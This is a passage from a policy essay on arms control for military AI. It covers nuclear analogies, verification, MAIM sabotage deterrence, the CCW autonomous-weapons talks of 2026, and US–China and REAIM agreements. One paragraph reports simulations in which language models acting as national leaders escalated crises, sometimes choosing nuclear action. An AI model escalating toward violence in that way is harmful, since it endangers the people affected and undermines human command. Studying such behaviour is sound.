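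When a Soviet computer warned of an American missile attack in 1983, Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to judge whether it was real. He also had a reason to doubt the computer, since he thought a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, as he later explained. A sailor watching a Phalanx gun in automatic mode has only seconds, and an officer approving a target from a ranked list may know nothing about it except what the software shows. Human control can prevent accidents only if the human has time and some independent information, and many proposals for "a human in the loop" guarantee neither. The same software fault can also be present in every drone that runs the same code, a problem the Soviet warning system did not have.

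### Private developers, digital form and fast change

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) accepts that nuclear history offers the best guidance available, but names three differences. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is digital, so it can't be counted the way missiles can. It also changes too fast for long negotiations. Kissinger and Allison were thinking mainly of the most advanced AI models, which only American and Chinese companies could then build, so these points apply somewhat differently to weapons.

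**Private developers.** Kissinger and Allison worry that companies competing to develop AI will give too little weight to national interests. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. But private shipyards built many of the dreadnoughts, and governments still managed to limit those ships. Governments were the only buyers of dreadnoughts, and they are still the only buyers of most finished weapons. Private development matters more for components, which can also have civilian buyers. The computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia came from Nvidia, which sells such modules for civilian robots and cameras.

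The most serious of the three differences is that military AI is digital. INF inspectors had an X-ray scanner at the factory gate and equipment that measured the neutrons coming from a missile's warheads. The banned SS-20 carried three warheads and the permitted SS-25 carried one, so the neutron readings differed. No comparable measurement exists for a drone's software. Researchers are trying to use the internal structure of neural networks to work out what they compute, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet provide proof that experts everywhere would accept.

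In 2023 some experts expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within five years, and Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints in place before then. Talks can be quick, though. The naval powers took less than three months in Washington to agree on limits that scrapped much of their fleets. Fast change in AI is a bigger problem for some rules than for others. A limit on computing power could be out of date within a year, while a rule that a person must approve each attack would mean the same thing whatever chip the weapon used.

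A fourth difference, according to Klyman and Piliero, is that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use and AI has none. They overstate how clear the nuclear line is. They describe extracting plutonium from used fuel as having no peaceful purpose, but France does it for civilian power stations, and the consultants of 1946 had great trouble drawing such a line. Even so, enriching uranium to bomb grade is a much clearer warning sign than anything an outsider could see in an image-recognition program.

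### Whether an autonomous drone counts as kinetic

Dumbacher makes a different objection to the nuclear comparison. She argues that states have sometimes put binding controls on kinetic technologies but have at most cooperated informally on information technologies. Arms control has relied on tests, quantities or uses that outsiders could see, and software offers few of these. Information technologies also do less tangible harm, so leaders feel less urgency. Her subject is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most mental work as well as people, which she expects to follow the path of the internet rather than the bomb. The table gives some of her examples.

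| Technology | Dumbacher's category | Main controls she lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear fission | Kinetic | Non-Proliferation Treaty, American–Soviet agreements |
| Chemical compounds | Kinetic | Geneva Protocol, Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Aviation | Kinetic | Chicago Convention on civil aviation |
| Autonomy | Kinetic | Non-binding Political Declaration |
| Internet | Non-kinetic | UN expert reports, confidence-building measures |
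| Radio spectrum | Non-kinetic | International Telecommunication Union rules |
| Automation | Non-kinetic | None |

The pattern is less clear than the table suggests. The Chicago Convention regulates airliners but does not limit bombers, and no rule on bombing held in the world wars. Radio rules bind governments, but the union's members kept their freedom over military radio. Both cases suggest that states regulate the civilian side of a technology more readily than the military side, whether or not the technology is kinetic.

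An autonomous drone fits neither category well. Its body is kinetic, but its advantage over a remotely controlled drone comes from its software. Dumbacher puts autonomy on the kinetic side, where it has the weakest control of any technology she lists. She puts automation on the other side, with precision-guided munitions and missile defence as examples of its military use, and finds no controls on it. Yet the ABM Treaty limited missile defences for 30 years by restricting interceptors, launchers and radars, without restricting the computers that ran them.

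The ABM case suggests classifying rules, rather than weapons, by whether they limit hardware or software. Rivals could check a hardware limit, such as a cap on how many large drones a state may own or how far they may fly, much as they checked launchers. A ban on letting drones choose their own targets limits software, and would face the problems Dumbacher describes. Hardware limits can fail too, since small drones are among the hardest things to tell apart from civilian products.

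### Electricity and the combustion engine

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. States never agreed to restrain either technology, although the engine made tanks, trucks and aircraft possible. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks and combat aircraft, but not engines. Likewise, the ban on blinding lasers covers one kind of laser weapon, not lasers in general.

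The nearest thing to an exception is the Treaty of Versailles, which barred Germany from making or importing aircraft engines in 1920. That ban was to last six months, and the victors imposed it on a defeated country.

A general-purpose technology is hard to restrain because so many people want it for non-military reasons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes this point by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons, whose value is mainly military. Companies would go on developing AI for profit even if governments ended their military rivalry in it, and armies would still push ahead if companies agreed to slow down.

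The choice of comparison affects what governments would try to control. Nuclear agreements often worked by controlling an ingredient, because nobody can make a bomb without uranium or plutonium. Similarly, many proposals for AI would control advanced computer chips, which only a few companies can make. Hatz notes that supporters of the idea acknowledge two limits: chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it without having trained it.

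Chip controls might still slow the largest AI models, including language models like the one in the Maven targeting system, but they would do little about small drones, whose guidance runs on a computer costing a few hundred dollars. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that computing power may track risk more closely in military systems than in AI generally, and call for research to test this. The Zaporizhzhia attack is evidence against that link, at least for small weapons. The history of the combustion engine suggests limiting particular weapons and uses instead.

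### The case for keeping the nuclear model

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, know these objections and still recommend the nuclear model. They give three reasons:

- Nuclear arms control dealt with dangers on a scale comparable to those of advanced military AI.
- It offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building ways to verify agreements and gain trust.
- AI researchers already know the basic ideas of nuclear deterrence, so the comparison helps them grasp the problem quickly.

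The strongest reason to compare military AI with nuclear weapons is the record of verification. No other case shows as clearly how two enemies worked out over decades what each could inspect without giving away too much. But that record is useful only if its methods carry over to AI, and many of them involved counting or measuring objects. The comparison of scale is reasonable for AI in nuclear command but not for a drone that can destroy one truck. The nuclear comparison is also familiar, which makes it easy to explain but has no bearing on its accuracy.

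Their worry about scale comes partly from experiments with language models. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models act as the leaders of rival countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them chose violent or nuclear action in rare cases. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that if armies relied on such models today, nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement, because no inspector could verify what the models would do in a crisis. The danger is real, but the models in these simulations had the authority to act, whereas current military systems mostly propose targets and a commander decides whether to go to war.

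The same reasoning leads them to the unusual proposal that each country might insist that its enemies keep humans in control of their weapons, because even a hostile officer is safer than an unpredictable machine. This resembles the American interest in locks on Soviet warheads, and is probably the most useful idea they take from the nuclear case.

Fujimoto and Benz also describe a less encouraging precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention. It has no formal verification system because biological research is spread across governments and companies worldwide, and nearly all of it has peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) think that AI may end up with voluntary reports that nobody checks, too.

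Wan and colleagues' data also show how unusual the verified nuclear treaties were. Of the 128 arms control agreements they examined from 1817 to 2021, nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has held since 1967 without inspectors, while verified treaties such as the INF Treaty and New START have ended. Wan and colleagues therefore seem too sweeping when they call agreements without oversight fragile. Researchers looking for models for military AI may find the many unverified agreements more relevant than the famous verified nuclear treaties.

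### Deterring a bid for AI dominance by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) borrows more directly from nuclear strategy in proposing "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). MAIM concerns superintelligence rather than drones. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and it might let one state dominate all the others.

Under MAIM, a state that tried to build such a system would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished. They would start covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and eventually wider hostilities. Hendrycks's example of a possible trigger is thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. Because every state would know that its project was vulnerable, none would try.

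Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to stop a rival's AI programme before it succeeds. Mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name, relies on the threat of retaliation with nuclear weapons that survive an attack. MAIM therefore has more in common with the American debate in the early 1960s about bombing China's nuclear plants, when officials doubted that they could find every target and expected China to rebuild.

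MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, raises the same doubts about AI in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it, because developers can go back to a version saved before the training run was corrupted. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could reach.

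Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs two years of work and a rival can sabotage it once a year, destroying six months of progress each time. The project would take three years instead of two. Sabotage would stop it for good only if each attack destroyed at least a full year's progress. A government that believes the prize is world domination would hardly give up because of one extra year.

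It would also be hard to know when to attack. MIRI expects AI to take over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a project crosses the threshold for an attack. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* adds that governments often misjudge their rivals' progress, as the United States did before the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and again before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap, capable models. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the whole scheme depends on judging this correctly. As Debs and Monteiro showed, such uncertainty can lead to attacks on programmes that do not exist.

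Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend MAIM by arguing that no superpower would let a rival gain an overwhelming lead without trying to stop it. Since states would threaten sabotage anyway, they argue, it is better to make those threats orderly and predictable. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, objects that it was unclear whether the original proposal was a forecast or a recommendation. The defence is plausible as a forecast that states will attempt sabotage, but stable deterrence also requires that the sabotage would work and that both sides know it.

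Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, take a different lesson from the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival would gain little by attacking. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Their approach is closer to what steadied the nuclear rivalry, when submarines and hardened silos made a first strike pointless. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, a state that still wanted to stop one could threaten only missile attacks. Resilience would therefore calm a rival only if the rival also believed it could tolerate coming second.

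Neither approach offers much for kinetic military AI. A bid for superintelligence would need a few enormous data centres, but hundreds of firms and workshops can add guidance to a drone. Ukraine has repeatedly attacked the Russian factory at Yelabuga that builds Shahed drones, and Russia has kept building them.

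## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Many firms and armies can build autonomous drones, so a general limit on them would need the agreement of many governments. Governments have sought such a limit since 2014 under the CCW, the UN treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to write an "instrument" on autonomous weapons by 2028. The treaty's 128 parties did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding.

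### From informal meetings to a draft text

The talks began as informal meetings of experts. In 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to the UN disarmament office's *Final report* (UNODA, 2025). In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including human responsibility for decisions to use a weapon. At the next review conference, in 2021, they could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

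In 2023 the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked their group of governmental experts for a set of "elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature". The elements could go into a treaty or into voluntary guidelines, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same text. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft and kept revising it. By September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

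The parties to the CCW decide everything by consensus, from a meeting's agenda to the text of a new protocol. Any one country can therefore block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains, and any agreement that passes is likely to contain only what the most reluctant countries will accept. The parties last added a protocol in 2003, on explosives left behind after a war.

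A protocol binds only the countries that join it, so a country does not need this veto to protect itself from unwanted obligations. The protocol on blinding lasers had 17 fewer members than the CCW itself in May 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 put its membership at 111 in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Still, a government that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons would have reasons to block it rather than just stay out. Other countries would judge its weapons by the new standard, its allies might refuse to operate alongside those weapons, and the standard could eventually become customary law.

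### The two-part proposal

The leading proposal would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC set out its version in 2021, with two bans:

- Unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
- Weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons".

The argument for banning unpredictable weapons is mainly legal, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot confine an attack to military targets. The ICRC objects to machines that target people partly on ethical grounds, because it does not want software to decide who is killed. It also doubts that software can recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender.

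All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on their targets, on how long and how widely they operate, and on the situations in which an army can use them. For example, an army might be allowed to use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

In den Bosch's draft still had a two-part structure when the group began its last session. On 1 September 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) praised its "structure of prohibitions and regulations" and urged governments to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. The text they adopted three days later was weaker. 日本時事新聞 reports that, in the ICRC's view, the group could not agree on what to prohibit or restrict and merely confirmed general principles of existing law. The text omitted a widely supported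 ban on unpredictable weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records Austria's complaint, at a preparatory meeting the following week, that a few delegations had forced "fundamental changes" at the last minute. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) names the United States and Russia. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's complaint supports his account.

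The agreed elements include some practical measures. Armies should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command, and responsibility for using a weapon cannot be transferred to the machine. Armies should also set appropriate limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. They should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible, and should guard against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too much.

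The elements also contain a working definition, which the talks had lacked for a decade. It covers weapons that can kill and that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes a weapon if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. A last-mile drone whose pilot has marked a tank would therefore be excluded. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify, because the definition does not settle whether the "specific target" was the petrol station or the propane tank.

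### What governments want and why

The United States argued for a non-binding instrument in a working paper of 4 November 2026, because governments could revise it as technology and military practice changed and could follow it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used it properly.

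The argument for a non-binding text has some merit, since Scharre and Lamberth found that legal status makes little difference to whether restraint holds. But a voluntary text can set strict limits, and according to Løvold, American delegates worked to weaken the limits as well as to avoid a treaty. The claim about civilians is plausible for some weapons but has little evidence so far.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each government to decide how. Russia has a veto in the CCW and so has an obvious interest in keeping the talks there. It called the CCW the best possible forum and described discussions elsewhere as counterproductive.

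**Israel** also opposes binding rules. In earlier rounds it argued that existing law was adequate and that autonomy could help armies comply with it.

**China** is less opposed to a treaty than the other large military powers. It told the preparatory meeting that it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian as listing China among countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. But China may give up little by supporting one. In a 2022 paper to the expert group, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal machines that operate with no human control, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways their makers did not expect. A ban on weapons with all of these features would leave China free to build almost any weapon its army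 is likely to want.

Britain prefers a non-binding agreement. It described the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as "uniquely suited" to autonomous weapons and asked for a mandate that would preserve the consensus reached in September. It did not join the 50 states that called on 22 October for a strict mandate to negotiate.

France and Germany joined that call, according to the Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). A month later the same newspaper listed both among the countries that resisted a new law and wanted a non-binding agreement. They may have backed away from their earlier position during the conference, or the later report may have grouped them with more reluctant allies. The October call is better evidence of their declared policy because they put their names to it, but it doesn't show how hard they pushed for it in closed meetings.

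The Guardian lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to consider one. This is surprising because Ukraine is at war and is testing weapons that choose their own targets. It may have judged that Russia would block a protocol anyway. Its wartime decision to suspend the mine ban also suggests that joining a treaty on autonomous weapons might not change what its army does.

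Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a treaty. According to Jurist, they mainly argued that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind. Austria added that without a common rule, each country would interpret the law for itself. The seven wanted negotiators to settle the remaining disputes, and Austria argued that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". They also feared that delay would make the problem harder to solve, as in Collingridge's dilemma. Brazil's delegate told the conference that these weapons were already in use and that governments were late in writing rules.

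Japan makes one of the more persuasive cases for caution. In a 2024 statement to the UN, it called for effective rules instead of legally binding ones and said every country with the relevant technology needed to take part. 日本時事新聞 points out that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

### How many countries support a treaty

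On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023, though that one mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views.

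Support for a treaty is weaker than the vote suggests. The resolution asks the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). An "instrument" can be voluntary, so a government could vote for the resolution and still oppose a binding rule.

A better measure is the count of 98 states in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the review conference. Jurist notes that this count includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument, so firm support was probably lower. Before the conference the ICRC had counted more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations. Campaigners also use a figure of 130, which covers statements by countries whether or not they belong to the CCW.

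Even by the lower counts, more than half of the CCW's members may have wanted a treaty. Because the CCW decides by consensus, this majority could pressure the opponents but not outvote them.

### The review conference of November 2026

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for this part of the conference, had proposed in October that governments negotiate a draft protocol by 2028. The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda that day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text.

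*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed as supporters of a treaty tried to win over both countries.

| Time | What governments would do |
| --- | --- |
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law and, where appropriate, develop new rules |
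| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately obstructing the talks while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept. But Russia was not the only obstacle to a treaty. The United States had rejected binding rules in writing two weeks earlier, and the Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) lists the country among the opponents, with Russia and Israel.

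According to 日本時事新聞, the final document gives the expert group until 2028 to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to specify the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons and how governments should carry them out. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. It must then recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The conference formally endorsed the September elements.

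| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states' proposal | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| American proposal | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The adopted mandate gives the group 20 days of meetings before its deadline, while each of the three proposals would have given it at least 25. The group needed 30 days to agree on elements that contain no new ban. It must also adopt its report by consensus, so a single country can again block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028.

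In a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss view has some merit, because the group previously had to list elements of an instrument and must now write the instrument itself. But the change does not settle the dispute over bans, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The group next meets on 1 March 2027.

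### Whether the two-part rule could work

The ban on unpredictable weapons would probably restrict armies the least, since few commanders want a weapon that might attack their own troops. But the phrase "sufficiently understood" is vague. Engineers cannot fully explain how a neural network recognises a tank, so a strict reading could ban nearly every weapon that uses a neural network. If the phrase were read loosely, the ban would cover almost none of them, because each army would declare its own weapons adequately tested. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring particular tests and error rates, but armies would be reluctant to show the results to their rivals, and an army that is losing a war may not wait for the tests.

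A ban on targeting people would be much clearer. The software in the Zaporizhzhia attack had a list of the kinds of object it would recognise and strike, and an army could comply by leaving people off such a list. Some cases would still be disputed, such as a drone that attacks trucks and kills the drivers. The mine ban, which allows mines that vehicles set off, has a similar boundary, and its members have coped with it.

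The ban would also let armies keep many of the autonomous weapons they value most for defence, such as the Phalanx and interceptor drones, but they would have to give up those that hunt individual soldiers. For now, armies can use piloted drones for this instead, so they would lose little at first. They would lose more if jamming made piloted drones useless beyond the reach of a fibre-optic cable. Ukraine and Russia, which both rely on small drones to kill infantry, would find the ban hardest to accept.

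Soldiers could obey many of the restrictions on other weapons. An operator can program a drone to search one square kilometre for 20 minutes and then shut down. This makes the restrictions easier to obey than the submarine rules of 1936. A duty to supervise the weapon is more difficult, because armies want autonomy largely so that a drone can keep working after it loses its link to the operator. The September elements call for a way to stop the weapon only where feasible, which exempts a drone that has lost its link.

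The restrictions are also conditional, and conditional rules have a worse record than complete bans. After any attack, the two sides could disagree about whether civilians were present or whether the area was small enough. The expert group has so far agreed only on conditional measures. If it has to choose, a narrow ban on targeting people looks more promising than a long list of duties qualified by "appropriate" and "feasible".

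The proposal's worst feature is the number of states it needs. The ban on bombs in orbit needed only two governments, but a general rule on autonomous weapons would have to include dozens of armies, several of them at war. The United States, Russia and Israel, three of the five governments that voted against the October resolution, have fought major wars since 2022.

### A treaty outside the CCW

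After the conference, Løvold wrote that governments serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already told governments in August that they had a procedural option if consensus failed. They could copy the landmine campaign, in which willing countries left the CCW and wrote their own treaty, or use the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote.

The UN General Assembly has advanced weapons treaties before. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly also authorised the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined.

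Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty outside the CCW within 15 months. They could also restore the bans that disappeared from the Geneva text. But the 163 votes in October are not evidence that enough governments would take part. Those governments asked the CCW to negotiate, and some may have done so to keep the talks there. The new rules China supports are rules within the CCW, and Britain wants to preserve the CCW's consensus.

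The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out of a general treaty on autonomous weapons. Their absence would matter more than it did for the cluster munitions treaty, because a general treaty is supposed to restrain the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons, and those armies could ignore it. Countries that fear Russia might also refuse to join, since five of them recently left the mine ban because of that fear.

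But staying in the CCW helps less than its defenders suggest. The main powers take part in its talks, but the talks have so far produced no new limit on their weapons, and those powers could decline to join any protocol that contained one. Supporters of a treaty are therefore choosing between strict rules that exclude the main powers and a text that includes them but mostly restates existing law. A strict treaty would still bind its members' forces, and it might make some non-members more careful, as the mine ban did with the United States until 2025.

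The two routes are compatible, as they were for landmines. Supporters of a treaty could use the meetings of 2027 and 2028 to improve the definition of autonomous weapons, while drafting among themselves a ban on targeting people. If one country then blocked the CCW text, the supporters could take their own text to the General Assembly. The main drawback is the delay, because by late 2028 Ukraine, Russia and the armies that learn from them may depend on weapons they are only testing today.

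## Agreements among a few powers on military AI

Two governments can agree on narrower measures by themselves while the 128 parties to the CCW argue over a mandate. A deal between the United States and China would leave out most of the world's armies, but it would cover two nuclear powers whose forces regularly encounter each other at sea, and Russia could not block it.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

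On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) adds that they stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary also included the nuclear statement.

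Earlier talks on military AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, had gone less well. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a "mismatch".

The Lima statement's single sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. American policy is broader. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, keeps a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. The word "informing" matters because a government could comply with the Lima statement while letting software alone judge whether enemy missiles were on the way, then giving its leader a few minutes to respond. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov caught in 1983 arose at the warning stage,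 before any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The statement also does not address whether an uncrewed craft may carry a nuclear weapon. In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced such a craft, an underwater drone now called Poseidon, which could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. If a human ordered Poseidon to attack, that would satisfy the Lima wording, but no crew would be aboard to notice a malfunction.

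### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open government talks on AI, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two governments held the first session that September, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up separate work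 on military crisis communications.

The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline but seems to serve a different purpose. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has described it as a way for each country to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own AI models. That would cover a dangerous model that got out of control, but perhaps not a collision between two drones. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the dialogue to cover the testing of advanced models and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

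Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent went further the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes no Chinese official on this. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

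If China confirms Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding will extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to conventional ones, but it will forbid very little. A general who orders an air campaign is a human involved in a major military action, even if software chooses every target. A strike on one truck by a drone that selected the target itself is probably not a "major" action. The two presidents could settle these questions when they meet in Miami in mid-December. Trump may not want to, since he rejected global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

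### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States has also tried to get a larger group of countries to support a voluntary text. Under its Political Declaration of November 2023, governments should review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and train operators to resist automation bias. Armies should test each system for well-defined uses and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban any weapon or require a human to approve each attack. The first version, from February 2023, included a call for human control over nuclear weapons, which the final version omitted.

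About 60 countries have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not. Most of its measures resemble what the Pentagon already required of itself, so the United States gave up little. The declaration could still be a useful model for a smaller army that wants testing rules but has none.

The Netherlands and South Korea lead a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each of which has produced a non-binding document. The table uses figures from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers in Singapore, and the official list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

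| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 states at the A Coruña summit signed on the day. They endorsed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", as Dawn reported. The official list of signatories includes Britain, France, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

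Diplomats at A Coruña blamed some of the hesitation on tension between the United States and its European allies, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The low number of signatures is therefore an imperfect measure of what governments think about military AI. According to RSIS, the summit ended with no indication of whether there would be a fourth.

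The Seoul text called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the A Coruña text does not mention it. RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states, which do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. It also notes that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state either voted against a UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained. Yet the United States, Britain and France had all endorsed the Seoul text, and Biden and Xi had made a similar statement in Lima. These governments seem willing to state the principle themselves but not to let others set its terms. That favours a statement negotiated among the nuclear powers over another UN resolution.

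### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

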